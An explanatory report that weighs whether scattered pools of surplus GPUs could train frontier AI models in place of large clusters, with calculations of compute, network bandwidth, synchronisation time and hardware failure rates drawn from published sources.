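# Can scattered surplus GPUs replace large clusters for training frontier AI models?

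## What frontier training needs and where surplus GPUs come from

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. Most of that computation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). The companies with the largest current models use tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs for months on a single training run, called a frontier run. Most of these runs take place in large clusters, where one fast network connects all the GPUs. Many other GPUs are in small pools, from a single server of eight up to about a thousand, with fast links inside each pool and slow links to everything outside it. Some of these pools are idle, and some are cheap to rent. Whether they could together replace a large cluster depends first on what the GPUs in a training run have to exchange, and how often.

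### One training step

Training proceeds in steps. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the GPUs run a batch of text through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position. The loss is a single number that measures how poorly these probabilities matched the actual next tokens. A backward pass then works back through the model's layers to compute the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly.

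A batch can run to millions of tokens, so many GPUs share it, and each gets a gradient from its own share only. Synchronisation averages these gradients. The update then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here g₁ to g_N are the gradients from the N shares, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Practical methods also keep a running summary of past gradients, but the steps happen in the same order.

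Training on scattered machines is difficult because the next forward pass needs the new parameters. In the standard method, no GPU can start step 1,001 until the slowest gradient from step 1,000 has arrived, so traffic comes in bursts, with all the GPUs sending at once. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, a guide to building GPU rental businesses, reported that most customers insisted on at least eight 400-gigabit-per-second network cards in each eight-GPU server, or one per GPU, just for traffic between servers.

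Engineers can divide training among GPUs in four ways. Data parallelism gives each replica (a full copy of the model) its own share of the batch, and the replicas exchange gradients once per step. The other three methods split the model itself, which is unavoidable at the frontier because no single GPU can hold it. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so the GPUs have to combine partial results several times per layer, or hundreds of times per step in a model with a hundred layers. Pipeline parallelism puts successive groups of layers on different GPUs and cuts the batch into slices. Each slice requires one exchange at every boundary between groups during the forward pass and another during the backward pass. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many specialised sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. The sub-networks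 sit on different GPUs, so every such layer has to send tokens to them and collect the results.

Large runs combine these methods and usually keep the ones that communicate most on the shortest, fastest links. Scattered pools can do the same if each can hold a whole replica of the model. Then only the exchange in data parallelism, which happens once per step, has to cross the slow links between pools. DiLoCo, a training method in which each replica takes many steps alone before synchronising, makes that exchange rare.

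### How large the frontier is now

The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, with two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. If a model uses a trillion parameters on each token, training it on 83 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI's inputs, estimated that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3 (2025). It based both estimates on the hardware and the length of the training run. When developers disclose too little for this, Epoch AI infers the total from benchmark scores. When its researchers tested that method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

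The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That record is probably out of date, since Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and the computation used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Informal estimates for 2026 are higher. In *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) put the year's largest models at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and guessed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was one of them. A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI* gets the same total from 200,000 H100s (Nvidia's standard training GPU of 2023 and 2024) running in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed for three months. Neither estimate comes from the developer, and the true figure could plausibly be half or twice as large.

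Chip counts are a little more certain. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The model was released in September 2026 and trained on Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that each chip does about as much arithmetic as 2.5 H100s, so the run used the equivalent of roughly 250,000 H100s. The PC Gamer article also mentions plans for 400,000 GPUs.

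Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines an H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100. The unit measures arithmetic speed but not the network between GPUs, so a thousand H100s in a thousand garages count the same as a thousand in one building.

In those units, Epoch AI's survey of data centres has these sites at the top:

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
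| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which draws on a SpaceX stock-market filing, reports that Colossus 2 had at least 440,000 Blackwell GPUs by June 2026, when the site's computing capacity was 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

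However, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that one facility can serve many jobs and users. Colossus 2 has three users, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor. The sites show how much computing a frontier developer could put on one job, but GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of how much a developer has actually used.

### A worked example

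Completing a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, in 100 days requires 5.8 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second. An H100 in a well-run job delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, some 40% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run needs about 145,000 H100s. That is some 18,000 servers of eight GPUs, or 283 pools of 512.

The number of GPUs needed depends on the arithmetic precision and the length of the run. Using 8-bit arithmetic doubles an H100's peak speed, which would halve the number of GPUs if training still used the same share of that peak. A longer run also needs fewer chips, but Epoch AI estimated that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a developer would do better to start later with better ones.

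| Total FLOP | Days | Useful FLOP per second per H100 | H100s | Pools of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 100 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 145,000 | 283 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 270 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 54,000 | 105 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 100 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 72,000 | 141 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 100 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 376,000 | 735 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 100 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 188,000 | 367 |

All of these figures are minimums. They assume that a GPU in a scattered pool does as much work per second as one in a large cluster, that nothing breaks, and that every pool is available for the whole run.

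The table leaves out the memory requirement. A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter itself, its gradient and a running summary of past gradients. A model with one trillion total parameters therefore needs around 200 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, just to hold its training state. A pool of 512 can manage that, but Nesov estimates the largest models of 2026 at ten trillion parameters, which would need about 2,000 H100s. A 512-GPU pool could hold a replica of such a model only with a leaner recipe or help from slower memory. Otherwise, the frequent exchanges of pipeline or expert parallelism would have to cross the slow links between pools.

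### The fall in rents of 2023–2024

Much of the appeal of using small pools of GPUs comes from a collapse in rental prices. In October 2024, Eugene Cheah reported in *$2 H100s* that renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour, down from more than $8 at the height of the 2023 shortage. The initial list price was about $4.70. By early 2024 several providers charged about $2.85, and by August customers could rent a small cluster at auction for a few days or weeks at $1 to $2 an hour per GPU. By Cheah's figures, an owner who had just bought H100s would lose money renting them out for less than $1.65 an hour.

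He begins his explanation with the contracts of 2023, when start-ups that wanted to train their own models reserved GPUs for three to five years, often paying half or more in advance to get to the front of the queue. Then good open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3 appeared, and most of these firms found it cheaper to adapt an existing model than to train a new one. Adapting a model usually takes one server and seldom more than four, while training from scratch takes at least about sixteen. The firms were left with GPUs they had already paid for, and any rent was better than none. GPUs delayed by the shortage reached the market at the same time.

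The largest developers left this market for the opposite reason. Cheah wrote that clusters of about a thousand servers had become too small for them, so they were building their own at a cost of billions.

So the surplus was in small clusters. Cheah described the typical underused cluster as having 8 to 64 servers, or 64 to 512 GPUs. He estimated that fewer than fifty teams in the world would want sixteen or more servers at any one time, while more than fifty clusters were above that size. Large clusters held their price, and he expected GPUs in them to keep renting for $2.90 an hour or more because customers who needed a large cluster had no alternative. He thought a 512-server cluster with a fast InfiniBand network might eventually cost more per GPU than a 16-server one. Voltage Park, a rental firm, was already charging extra for machines with InfiniBand.

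Cheah sells access to open models and gains from cheap GPUs, and the counts of teams and clusters are his own estimates. The prices are from 2024 and are a poor guide to 2026. The price gap between small and large clusters is the more lasting observation. Buyers were paying extra for chips that were already connected, and anyone who could train across many unconnected clusters would not need to pay that premium.

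### Four kinds of surplus

"Surplus GPUs" can mean several quite different things, and a stranger with money can get at only some of them.

Cheah wrote mostly about resold reservations, where a firm has a contract for more GPU time than it needs and sells the rest through a reseller such as SF Compute, Runpod or Together AI. Anyone can rent these data-centre machines, which have proper networks inside each cluster. The supply lasts only as long as the underlying contracts, and the seller may want the machines back.

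Small rental clusters belong to companies whose whole business is renting them out. Anyone can rent them, and they are surplus only when customers are few. Patel and Nishball counted a couple of dozen young GPU clouds in October 2024, most with fewer than 10,000 GPUs or none yet installed, and gave 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs as the usual cluster sizes. Some venture-capital firms offer similar clusters, of 512 or about a thousand GPUs, on generous terms, but only to companies they have invested in.

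The most scattered surplus GPUs are in company servers that sit idle at night, gaming computers, and machines left over from cryptocurrency mining. Online marketplaces let private owners rent this hardware to strangers, but a company with confidential data on its servers has good reason not to list them. Cheah judged the great majority of former mining GPUs unusable for training because the connections between the card and the rest of the machine, and between machines, are too slow.

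Off-peak capacity inside large clouds may be the biggest of the four sources. Epoch AI reports that the data centres in its survey draw on average 60–80% of the power they could, because of idle time and maintenance. If the whole gap at Colossus 2 were idle chips, it would equal 295,000 to 590,000 H100-equivalents, two to four times what the worked example needs. The real figure is lower because some of the gap is maintenance. These chips already share a fast network with thousands of others, so the owner is much better placed than any outsider to use them. Public clouds sell some of their spare machines to outside customers at a discount, on the condition that they can take them back at short notice. At a private site, the owner decides who gets the spare hours.

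## Calculations of how much data must pass between GPUs

Spare GPUs inside a large cloud already share a fast network, but those elsewhere are connected by slower links. How much this slows a training run depends mostly on how many bits must cross those links and how many bits per second they carry, so simple arithmetic gives a useful estimate.

### Network levels and their speeds

NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, carries data between the eight GPUs in an H100 server or the 72 in one of the newer Blackwell racks. Traffic between servers and racks goes through network cards, cables and switches that use either the InfiniBand or the Ethernet standard. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives the capacity of a pair of optical fibres between two sites as 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) each, and that of a business internet connection as 10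 Gbps. Home connections typically upload at about 60 megabits per second (Mbps), according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

| Level | Speed in each direction | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, within a server or rack | 3,600 Gbps per H100, 7,200 per Blackwell GPU | 10 microseconds for an exchange among eight GPUs |
| InfiniBand or Ethernet, between racks | 400 Gbps per GPU | 1 microsecond per message |
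| Dedicated fibre, between sites | 51,200 Gbps per fibre pair | 5 microseconds per kilometre |
| Business internet | 10 Gbps for the whole pool | 100 milliseconds |
| Home internet | 0.06 Gbps upload | similar or worse |

The fibre looks fastest only because its speed is the total shared by a whole site. A site with 100,000 GPUs would need about 780 fibre pairs to give each GPU a 400 Gbps connection outside the site. Speeds inside clusters are still rising. Berdesinski, Montigny and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Through the Network Wall*, modelled a projected Nvidia system with 144 GPUs per rack, 28,800 Gbps per GPU within the rack and 6,400 Gbps between racks.

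Tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic inside each layer, needs the fastest of these levels. In the usual scheme, the GPUs add up their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, and must wait for the sum each time. A model with 100 layers, each of which represents a token as 12,288 numbers, has about 180 billion parameters. If eight H100s split it this way, each must receive about 138 million bits per token. The arithmetic for one token takes the eight GPUs 0.34 milliseconds. The transfer takes 0.04 milliseconds over NVLink, 0.34 over a 400 Gbps card, and 5.5 over a 25 Gbps link, even if each GPU has one to itself.

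By this calculation, moving the traffic from NVLink to InfiniBand cuts training speed by about 45% if none of the transfer overlaps with arithmetic. *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler*, a post by SkyPilot, which sells scheduling software, cites a Hugging Face measurement of a 43% loss. Hugging Face's set-up was different, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation clearly gets the rough size of the effect right.

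Expert parallelism has the same problem, because the next layer cannot start until the tokens are back from their experts. SkyPilot quotes an Nvidia figure that this traffic can take up to 60% of training time when the experts are spread across 64 GPUs in eight-GPU servers and the exchange is unoptimised. *X-MoE* (2025) timed such exchanges on Frontier, an American supercomputer. The time stayed roughly level from 32 GPUs to 256, the number in one Frontier rack, and then rose sharply. At 512 and 1,024 GPUs, some exchanges took more than half a second. The researchers suspected that other jobs were congesting the links between racks, and they kept each group of experts to 256 GPUs.

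Giving every GPU full speed to every other GPU costs more per GPU as a cluster grows. A switch has a fixed number of ports, so a bigger cluster needs more levels of switches to connect the switches below. *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (2026) reports that with 64-port switches, two levels can serve 2,048 GPUs and three can serve 65,536. A fourth level means 50% more cables and 40% more switches per GPU. The cables also get longer, and long cables need expensive optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reported that transceivers with a reach of 500 metres to 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much as those that reach 50 metres, and that those reaching beyond 2 kilometres cost more than ten times as much.

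Patel and Nishball knew of nobody who paid for full-speed connections throughout a large cluster. Builders instead group GPUs into islands, with full-speed connections inside each island and slower ones between islands. In one Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs, the network between the eight islands was seven times slower than the network inside them. Developers then fit the training to the network, using tensor parallelism inside a server, pipeline parallelism inside an island and data parallelism between islands.

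A large cluster is already a group of pools with slower links between them than within them, but in a design like Meta's, those slower links still provide about 57 Gbps per GPU. When 512 GPUs share one 25 Gbps line, each gets about 0.05 Gbps, less than a thousandth as much.

### How long one synchronisation takes

If every pool holds a full replica of the model, only the gradients have to travel between pools. The time for one exchange is roughly:

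T = 2 × P × b / B

P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits sent per parameter, and B is the speed of each pool's link in bits per second.

The factor of 2 comes from the replicas having to add up their gradients and then share the result. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) proves that this is close to the minimum when messages carry running totals. With N replicas, it takes at least N − 1 messages for any replica to get the complete sum, and N − 1 more for all the others to get it. Each replica therefore receives 2(N − 1)/N gradients on average, which is one for two replicas and almost two for hundreds. Some cluster networks can add the gradients themselves, which cuts each GPU's traffic by about half.

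Epoch AI applied the formula to a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 63 million, which comes to about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per parameter over a 60 Mbps home connection, one update takes

2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 / (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about 8 days, and the whole run takes some 5,000 years. Epoch AI also worked backwards from a limit of ten minutes per exchange and found that the largest model the same connection could handle has about 600 million parameters.

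Few people would try to train such a model over home connections, so a better test is a pool with a good business line of 25 Gbps:

| Link per replica | Bits per parameter | One synchronisation | 235,000 synchronisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Mbps | 32 | 8.3 days | 5,300 years |
| 60 Mbps | 4 | 25 hours | 670 years |
| 25 Gbps | 32 | 29 minutes | 12.8 years |
| 25 Gbps | 16 | 14 minutes | 6.4 years |
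| 25 Gbps | 4 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 years |
| 512 cards of 400 Gbps | 32 | 0.2 seconds | 14 hours |

To finish 235,000 updates in 100 days, the pools must complete one every 37 seconds. Even if they compute and transmit at the same time, the 25 Gbps line is 47 times too slow at 32 bits per value and six times too slow at 4 bits. Synchronising less often, as in DiLoCo, could close the remaining sixfold gap if the model still learns as well.

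The last row of the table shows that GPUs in a large cluster avoid this problem by splitting the transfer, although the same formula applies. If a replica occupies 512 GPUs, each GPU first collects the sum of one 512th of the gradient from the others in its replica. It then exchanges only that slice with its counterparts in the other replicas, through its own 400 Gbps card. Finally, the GPUs in each replica share the finished slices with each other. Together the 512 cards carry over 200,000 Gbps. Even if the links between islands were seven times slower, the exchange would take only 1.5 seconds. GPUs in a scattered pool can divide the gradient in the same way, but every slice still has to leave through the same 25 Gbps line.

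### When a pool cannot hold the model

The formula assumes that each pool can store a whole replica, which takes a lot of memory for the largest models. *The Life of a Token* (2026) says that training often needs 4 to 10 times as much memory as the model itself. Patel and Nishball give a figure of up to 10.8 terabytes for the parameters and the running summaries of past gradients in a 1.8-trillion-parameter model, or 6 bytes per parameter. The more common recipe needs 16 bytes per parameter. At 16 bytes, a server of eight H100s can hold a replica with up to 40 billion parameters, and a pool of 512 H100s can hold one with up to 2.6 trillion. At 6 bytes, these limits rise to 107 billion and 6.8 trillion. The practical limits are lower because the GPUs must also store intermediate results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass.

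If the model does not fit in one pool, the pools have to split it. Pipeline parallelism, which puts successive groups of layers in different pools, copes best with slow links, especially as models get wider. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law. In its simplified pipeline, each stage multiplies two n × n matrices and sends the result to the next stage. The multiplication takes about n³ operations, while the result contains n² numbers. If n doubles, the arithmetic grows eightfold and the traffic only fourfold, so the link has twice as long to carry each number. In a language model, doubling the width of every layer quadruples the arithmetic per token but only doubles the data per token that crosses each boundary between pools.

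The square-cube law does not help with data parallelism, because the gradient contains one number for every parameter, so widening the model increases traffic as fast as it increases arithmetic. Only a larger batch for each replica improves the ratio of arithmetic to traffic. Tensor parallelism does benefit from the law in theory, but Ryabinin and colleagues estimated that at 500 Mbps it would become practical only for layers more than 65,536 units wide.

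Even for a pipeline, the benefit depends on how much computing power each link serves. Suppose a 512-GPU pool runs a middle section of a model whose layers are 12,288 wide. It must send 12,288 numbers per token in the forward pass and as many again in the backward pass. At 16 bits per number, a 25 Gbps line can carry that for 64,000 tokens a second. To keep its H100s busy at that rate, the pool would have to hold almost 300 layers, more than twice as many as Meta's largest Llama 3 model has. If the layers were four times as wide, 74 would be enough, but they would contain over two trillion parameters. Ryabinin and colleagues had a much easier task, using low-power GPUs connected by links of under 200 Mbps.

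### Limits inside one large cluster

Data transfer limits large clusters too. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month training run could get before the GPUs spent too much of their time waiting for data, assuming eight-GPU H100 servers connected by InfiniBand.

A larger run needs more GPUs to finish in the same three months. Because the work in a single training step grows more slowly than the run as a whole, each GPU gets a smaller block of every matrix multiplication. Shrinking a block reduces the arithmetic more than the data that must be moved. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in 8-bit arithmetic for each byte it moves to or from memory. Once a block measures less than roughly 900 numbers on each side, the GPU has to wait for data. Slow links between GPUs require even larger blocks. In the simulations, runs on H100s fell below 80% of the efficiency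 of a single GPU at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models. The lower figure is about 40 times the size of Grok 4's run.

A developer can go past this point by accepting lower efficiency and buying more GPUs. The second limit, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph called the latency wall, is stricter. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a short derivation. By a common rule, a model with N parameters should train on 20N tokens, so with batches of B tokens it needs 20N/B steps. Each step includes at least four matrix multiplications per layer, which have to happen one after another. If each takes at least a time d, however many GPUs share it, a run of length t can train at most

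N = t × B / (80 × layers × d)

parameters. With three months, 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and 9 microseconds, N comes to about 400 trillion, and the run to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Both results are rough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the uncertainty in their formulas at one or two orders of magnitude, and they left out hardware failures. Their most important assumption concerns batch size. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond the critical batch size, adding tokens hardly improves each step. They assumed that this critical size grows only with the sixth root of a run's total computation. A few days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper came out, Zhang and colleagues published a rule under which it grows faster. Epoch AI reported that using this rule raises the first limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

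Later evidence also supports larger batches. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the number of training tokens and hardly at all with the number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of 63 million tokens, about 16 times the size usually assumed in the calculations. Epoch AI's study of the power problem includes a plan for a 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP run, past the first limit, with 1.1 billion tokens per batch. Hardware has also improved. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that connecting all the GPUs in a cluster with NVLink would raise the limit for ordinary models to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and NVLink now connects 72 GPUs in a rack.

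Other changes have made the problem harder. Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter (Epoch AI mentions up to 480), which adds steps that must run in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also assumed that each token goes to one expert, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts. In the simulation by Berdesinski and colleagues, 2,304 GPUs trained a 20-trillion-parameter model with 16 experts per token. With one expert of each layer on every GPU, exchanges took up 36% of each step. With a more ordinary mix of methods, the GPUs were busy only 56% of the time. The team simulated a future system to make the case for a new kind of switch, but the result suggests that mixture-of-experts models could run into network limits well before 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

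The limit of 2 × 10²⁸ now looks too low for models without experts and uncertain for mixture-of-experts models. No training run has tested it. Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026 is about one-fifteenth of that limit. At fivefold growth a year, models would reach it in under two years.

Larger batches would help scattered pools too. Pools that synchronise after every step do so once per batch, so batches ten times as large would cut total traffic to a tenth.

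### The dispute over ordinary internet links

Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers because the internet is too slow and unreliable. He explained in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that each chip or cable data passes through adds a fixed delay, and longer routes have more of these hops. Light in optical fibre also travels at only two-thirds of its full speed, and large transfers have to queue for limited bandwidth. The article presented training across several small data centres as more promising, though somewhat less efficient.

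Pluralis Research takes the opposite view, but it has a commercial interest in doing so because it wants to train models on volunteers' machines. Its case predates Erdil's remarks, so it answers the general objection rather than his version. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, conceded that nodes on the internet would have about 200 Mbps where a data centre has about 500 Gbps, but he saw no fundamental technical obstacle. Researchers had already used a form of pipeline parallelism to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters over 200 Mbps links, at about half the normal speed. Long argued that pipelines become more efficient as the work per node grows, and that very deep models trained this way could reach a trillion parameters. He also thought that using each device inefficiently matters less when its owner is using it for everyday tasks at the same time.

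Erdil is right about the effect of delay on tensor parallelism. Raising the delay in the latency-wall formula from 9 microseconds to an internet delay of 100 milliseconds limits the largest possible model to about 32 billion parameters and the largest run to about 10²³ FLOP, thousands of times smaller than Grok 4's. Delay adds little time to data parallelism. If 283 pools passed their gradients up and down a tree of connections, each update would involve about 18 delays in a row, or 1.8 seconds, which would add five days over 235,000 updates.

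Bandwidth is the bigger obstacle. At 200 Mbps and 32 bits per parameter, each update of the 671-billion-parameter model would take 2.5 days, and the full training run would take 1,600 years. A home computer could not hold a full copy of that model anyway, so Long relied on pipelines.

He pointed out that the parameters of a single layer of Llama 3 70B take up only about 2 gigabytes. Training needs about eight times as much, or 16 gigabytes, which still fits on a good gaming card, so he is right about memory. But the card is limited by how fast it can pass on its results. The layer is 8,192 numbers wide, and a 200 Mbps link can carry its forward and backward traffic for about 760 tokens a second. At that rate the card does 4.6 × 10¹² useful FLOP per second, around 1% of what an H100 does in a well-run job. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need nearly 13 million such machines to finish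 in 100 days.

If Pluralis could compress this traffic a hundredfold without harming the model, the link would no longer slow the card down. Epoch AI reports that the company has reached that level of compression in a model with 8 billion parameters. Some of Pluralis' own posts are more cautious than Long's essay. *Beyond Top-K* describes 90% compression and a doubling of training speed, but says this is not enough to match a data centre when bandwidth is 100 to 1,000 times lower. *A Third Path: Protocol Learning* calls splitting a model over slow links an unsolved research problem.

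In a 2025 study of internet training, Epoch AI concluded that bandwidth is unlikely to limit the scale of such training soon, because developers can combine several ways of reducing traffic, although many of these are untested at large scale. This is closer to Long's conclusion than to Erdil's. The calculation for pools of data-centre GPUs gives some support to this view. It covers a run of Grok 4's size on 283 pools of 512 H100s, each with a replica of 2.5 trillion parameters. Epoch AI's plan uses a rule from Bergsma and colleagues that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the number of training tokens. For 83 trillion tokens, this gives batches of about 220 million tokens, with an update every 23 seconds. Over a 25 Gbps line, one exchange takes 13 minutes at 4 bits, or 34 training steps, and 53 minutes at 16 bits, or 137 steps. The line could therefore keep up if the pools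 synchronised that rarely and went on computing during the transfer. Epoch AI notes that DiLoCo's developers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, though on far smaller models. Over a 200 Mbps line, the 4-bit exchange would take 28 hours, or about 4,300 steps.

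## Operating records of how often large clusters fail

The traffic calculations assume that every GPU works for the whole run, but GPUs break. In a synchronous job, all the GPUs exchange results at every step. Each one holds a slice of the model or a share of the batch that the next exchange needs, so when one breaks, the rest wait until a time limit ends the job. The usual communication software also doesn't let the list of participants change after the job starts, so engineers have to replace the broken server and restart every GPU from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

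### The failure-rate rule

Suppose each GPU fails at random, independently of the others, once every m hours on average. The chance that one GPU lasts t hours is e^(−t/m). The chance that all N of them last that long is e^(−Nt/m), which is the same formula with m/N in place of m. The job's mean time to failure, the average running time before a fault interrupts it, is therefore

M = m / N

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts m, the average time between failures for one GPU, at 50,000 hours, or almost six years. At that rate, a job on 1,000 GPUs runs for 50 hours between failures, a job on 16,000 for about 3 hours, and a job on 100,000 for 30 minutes.

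### What the operators recorded

Epoch AI calculated the 50,000 hours from interruptions in Meta's training of Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. The rule gives the same rate only because it is based on this count. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Even so, goodput, the share of the job's time spent on useful training steps, stayed above 90%.

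*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test. It analyses 11 months of logs from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. The logs cover 4 million jobs of very different sizes and 150 million GPU-hours. The study counted a failure if a server stopped responding, or if a job crashed around the time an automatic check found a serious fault. For jobs of more than 32 GPUs, the time to failure fell as the number of GPUs rose, much as the rule predicts. The paper projects a time to failure of 1.8 hours at 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes at 131,072.

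Both projections imply about one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the mean time to failure at 1,024 GPUs would be 29 hours, but the paper gives 7.9 hours. That figure is hard to believe, because the paper gives around 10 hours for jobs of about 4,000 GPUs, and larger jobs should fail sooner.

The failure rate on the larger cluster also varied between 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year, as engineers fixed a driver bug, added new checks and dealt with a batch of bad network links. Servers in the smaller cluster failed about a third as often.

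*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two jobs on 9,600 GPUs. One lasted three months and had 175 incidents, and the other lasted one month and had 125. Some incidents were deliberate restarts, for instance to install new code. Excluding those restarts, the first job stopped about every 14 hours and the second about every 8. Goodput reached 97%. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had goodput of 95–97% and 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours.

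*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives figures for two smaller runs. BLOOM, an open model trained on 384 GPUs, had one or two GPU failures a week, and OPT, which Meta trained on 992, was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a South Korean cluster of 504 newer B200 GPUs, where a training job on 480 of them stopped abnormally every 56 hours.

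| Run | Source | GPUs | Hours between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* | 384 | 84–168 | 32,000–65,000 |
| K2 | *LLM360 K2* | 480 | about 170 | 80,000 |
| B200 cluster | *From Detection to Recovery* | 480 | 56 | 27,000 |
| OPT | *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* | 992 | 8 | 8,000 |
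| ByteDance, three-month job | Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | 14 | 130,000 |
| ByteDance, one-month job | Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | 8 | 74,000 |
| Llama 3 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 3.1 | 51,000 |
| Meta research cluster (projected) | Kokolis and colleagues | 16,384 | 1.8 | 29,000 |
| Meta recurring job | Salpekar and colleagues | 32,000 | 2.6 | 83,000 |

The last column varies about sixteenfold, though it would be the same in every row if the rule fully explained the failure rates. Some of the variation arises because the K2 figure includes only hardware failures, while the OPT figure includes all failures. But 50,000 hours is clearly a middling value for a well-run cluster, and a new or badly run one can fail several times as often.

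### Checkpoints, spares and restarts

Frequent checkpoints limit how much work a failure destroys, but each one takes time. If saving takes c, the job saves every t, and a restart takes r, the share of time lost is roughly

c / t + t / (2M) + r / M

The middle term reflects that a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The best interval is t = √(2cM). For Llama 3, Epoch AI used 2.5 seconds for c, which gives a checkpoint every four minutes and a loss of 2.1% before counting restarts. On the B200 cluster, where saving took 18 seconds, the best interval was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 134 minutes during most of the run, so they lost about 2.2% instead of 1.3%.

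ByteDance found a way to save the training state after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%. Each GPU copies its part of the state into its own server's ordinary memory and sends a second copy to another server when the network is idle. The two servers always belong to different groups, so engineers can remove a whole group without losing both copies.

Salpekar and colleagues timed the parts of a restart on up to 98,000 GPUs and found that the total could reach ten minutes. Finding a replacement server took up to five minutes if the job released all its GPUs and requested a new set. Setting up the network connections took 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds at 98,000. The first training step then took several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step.

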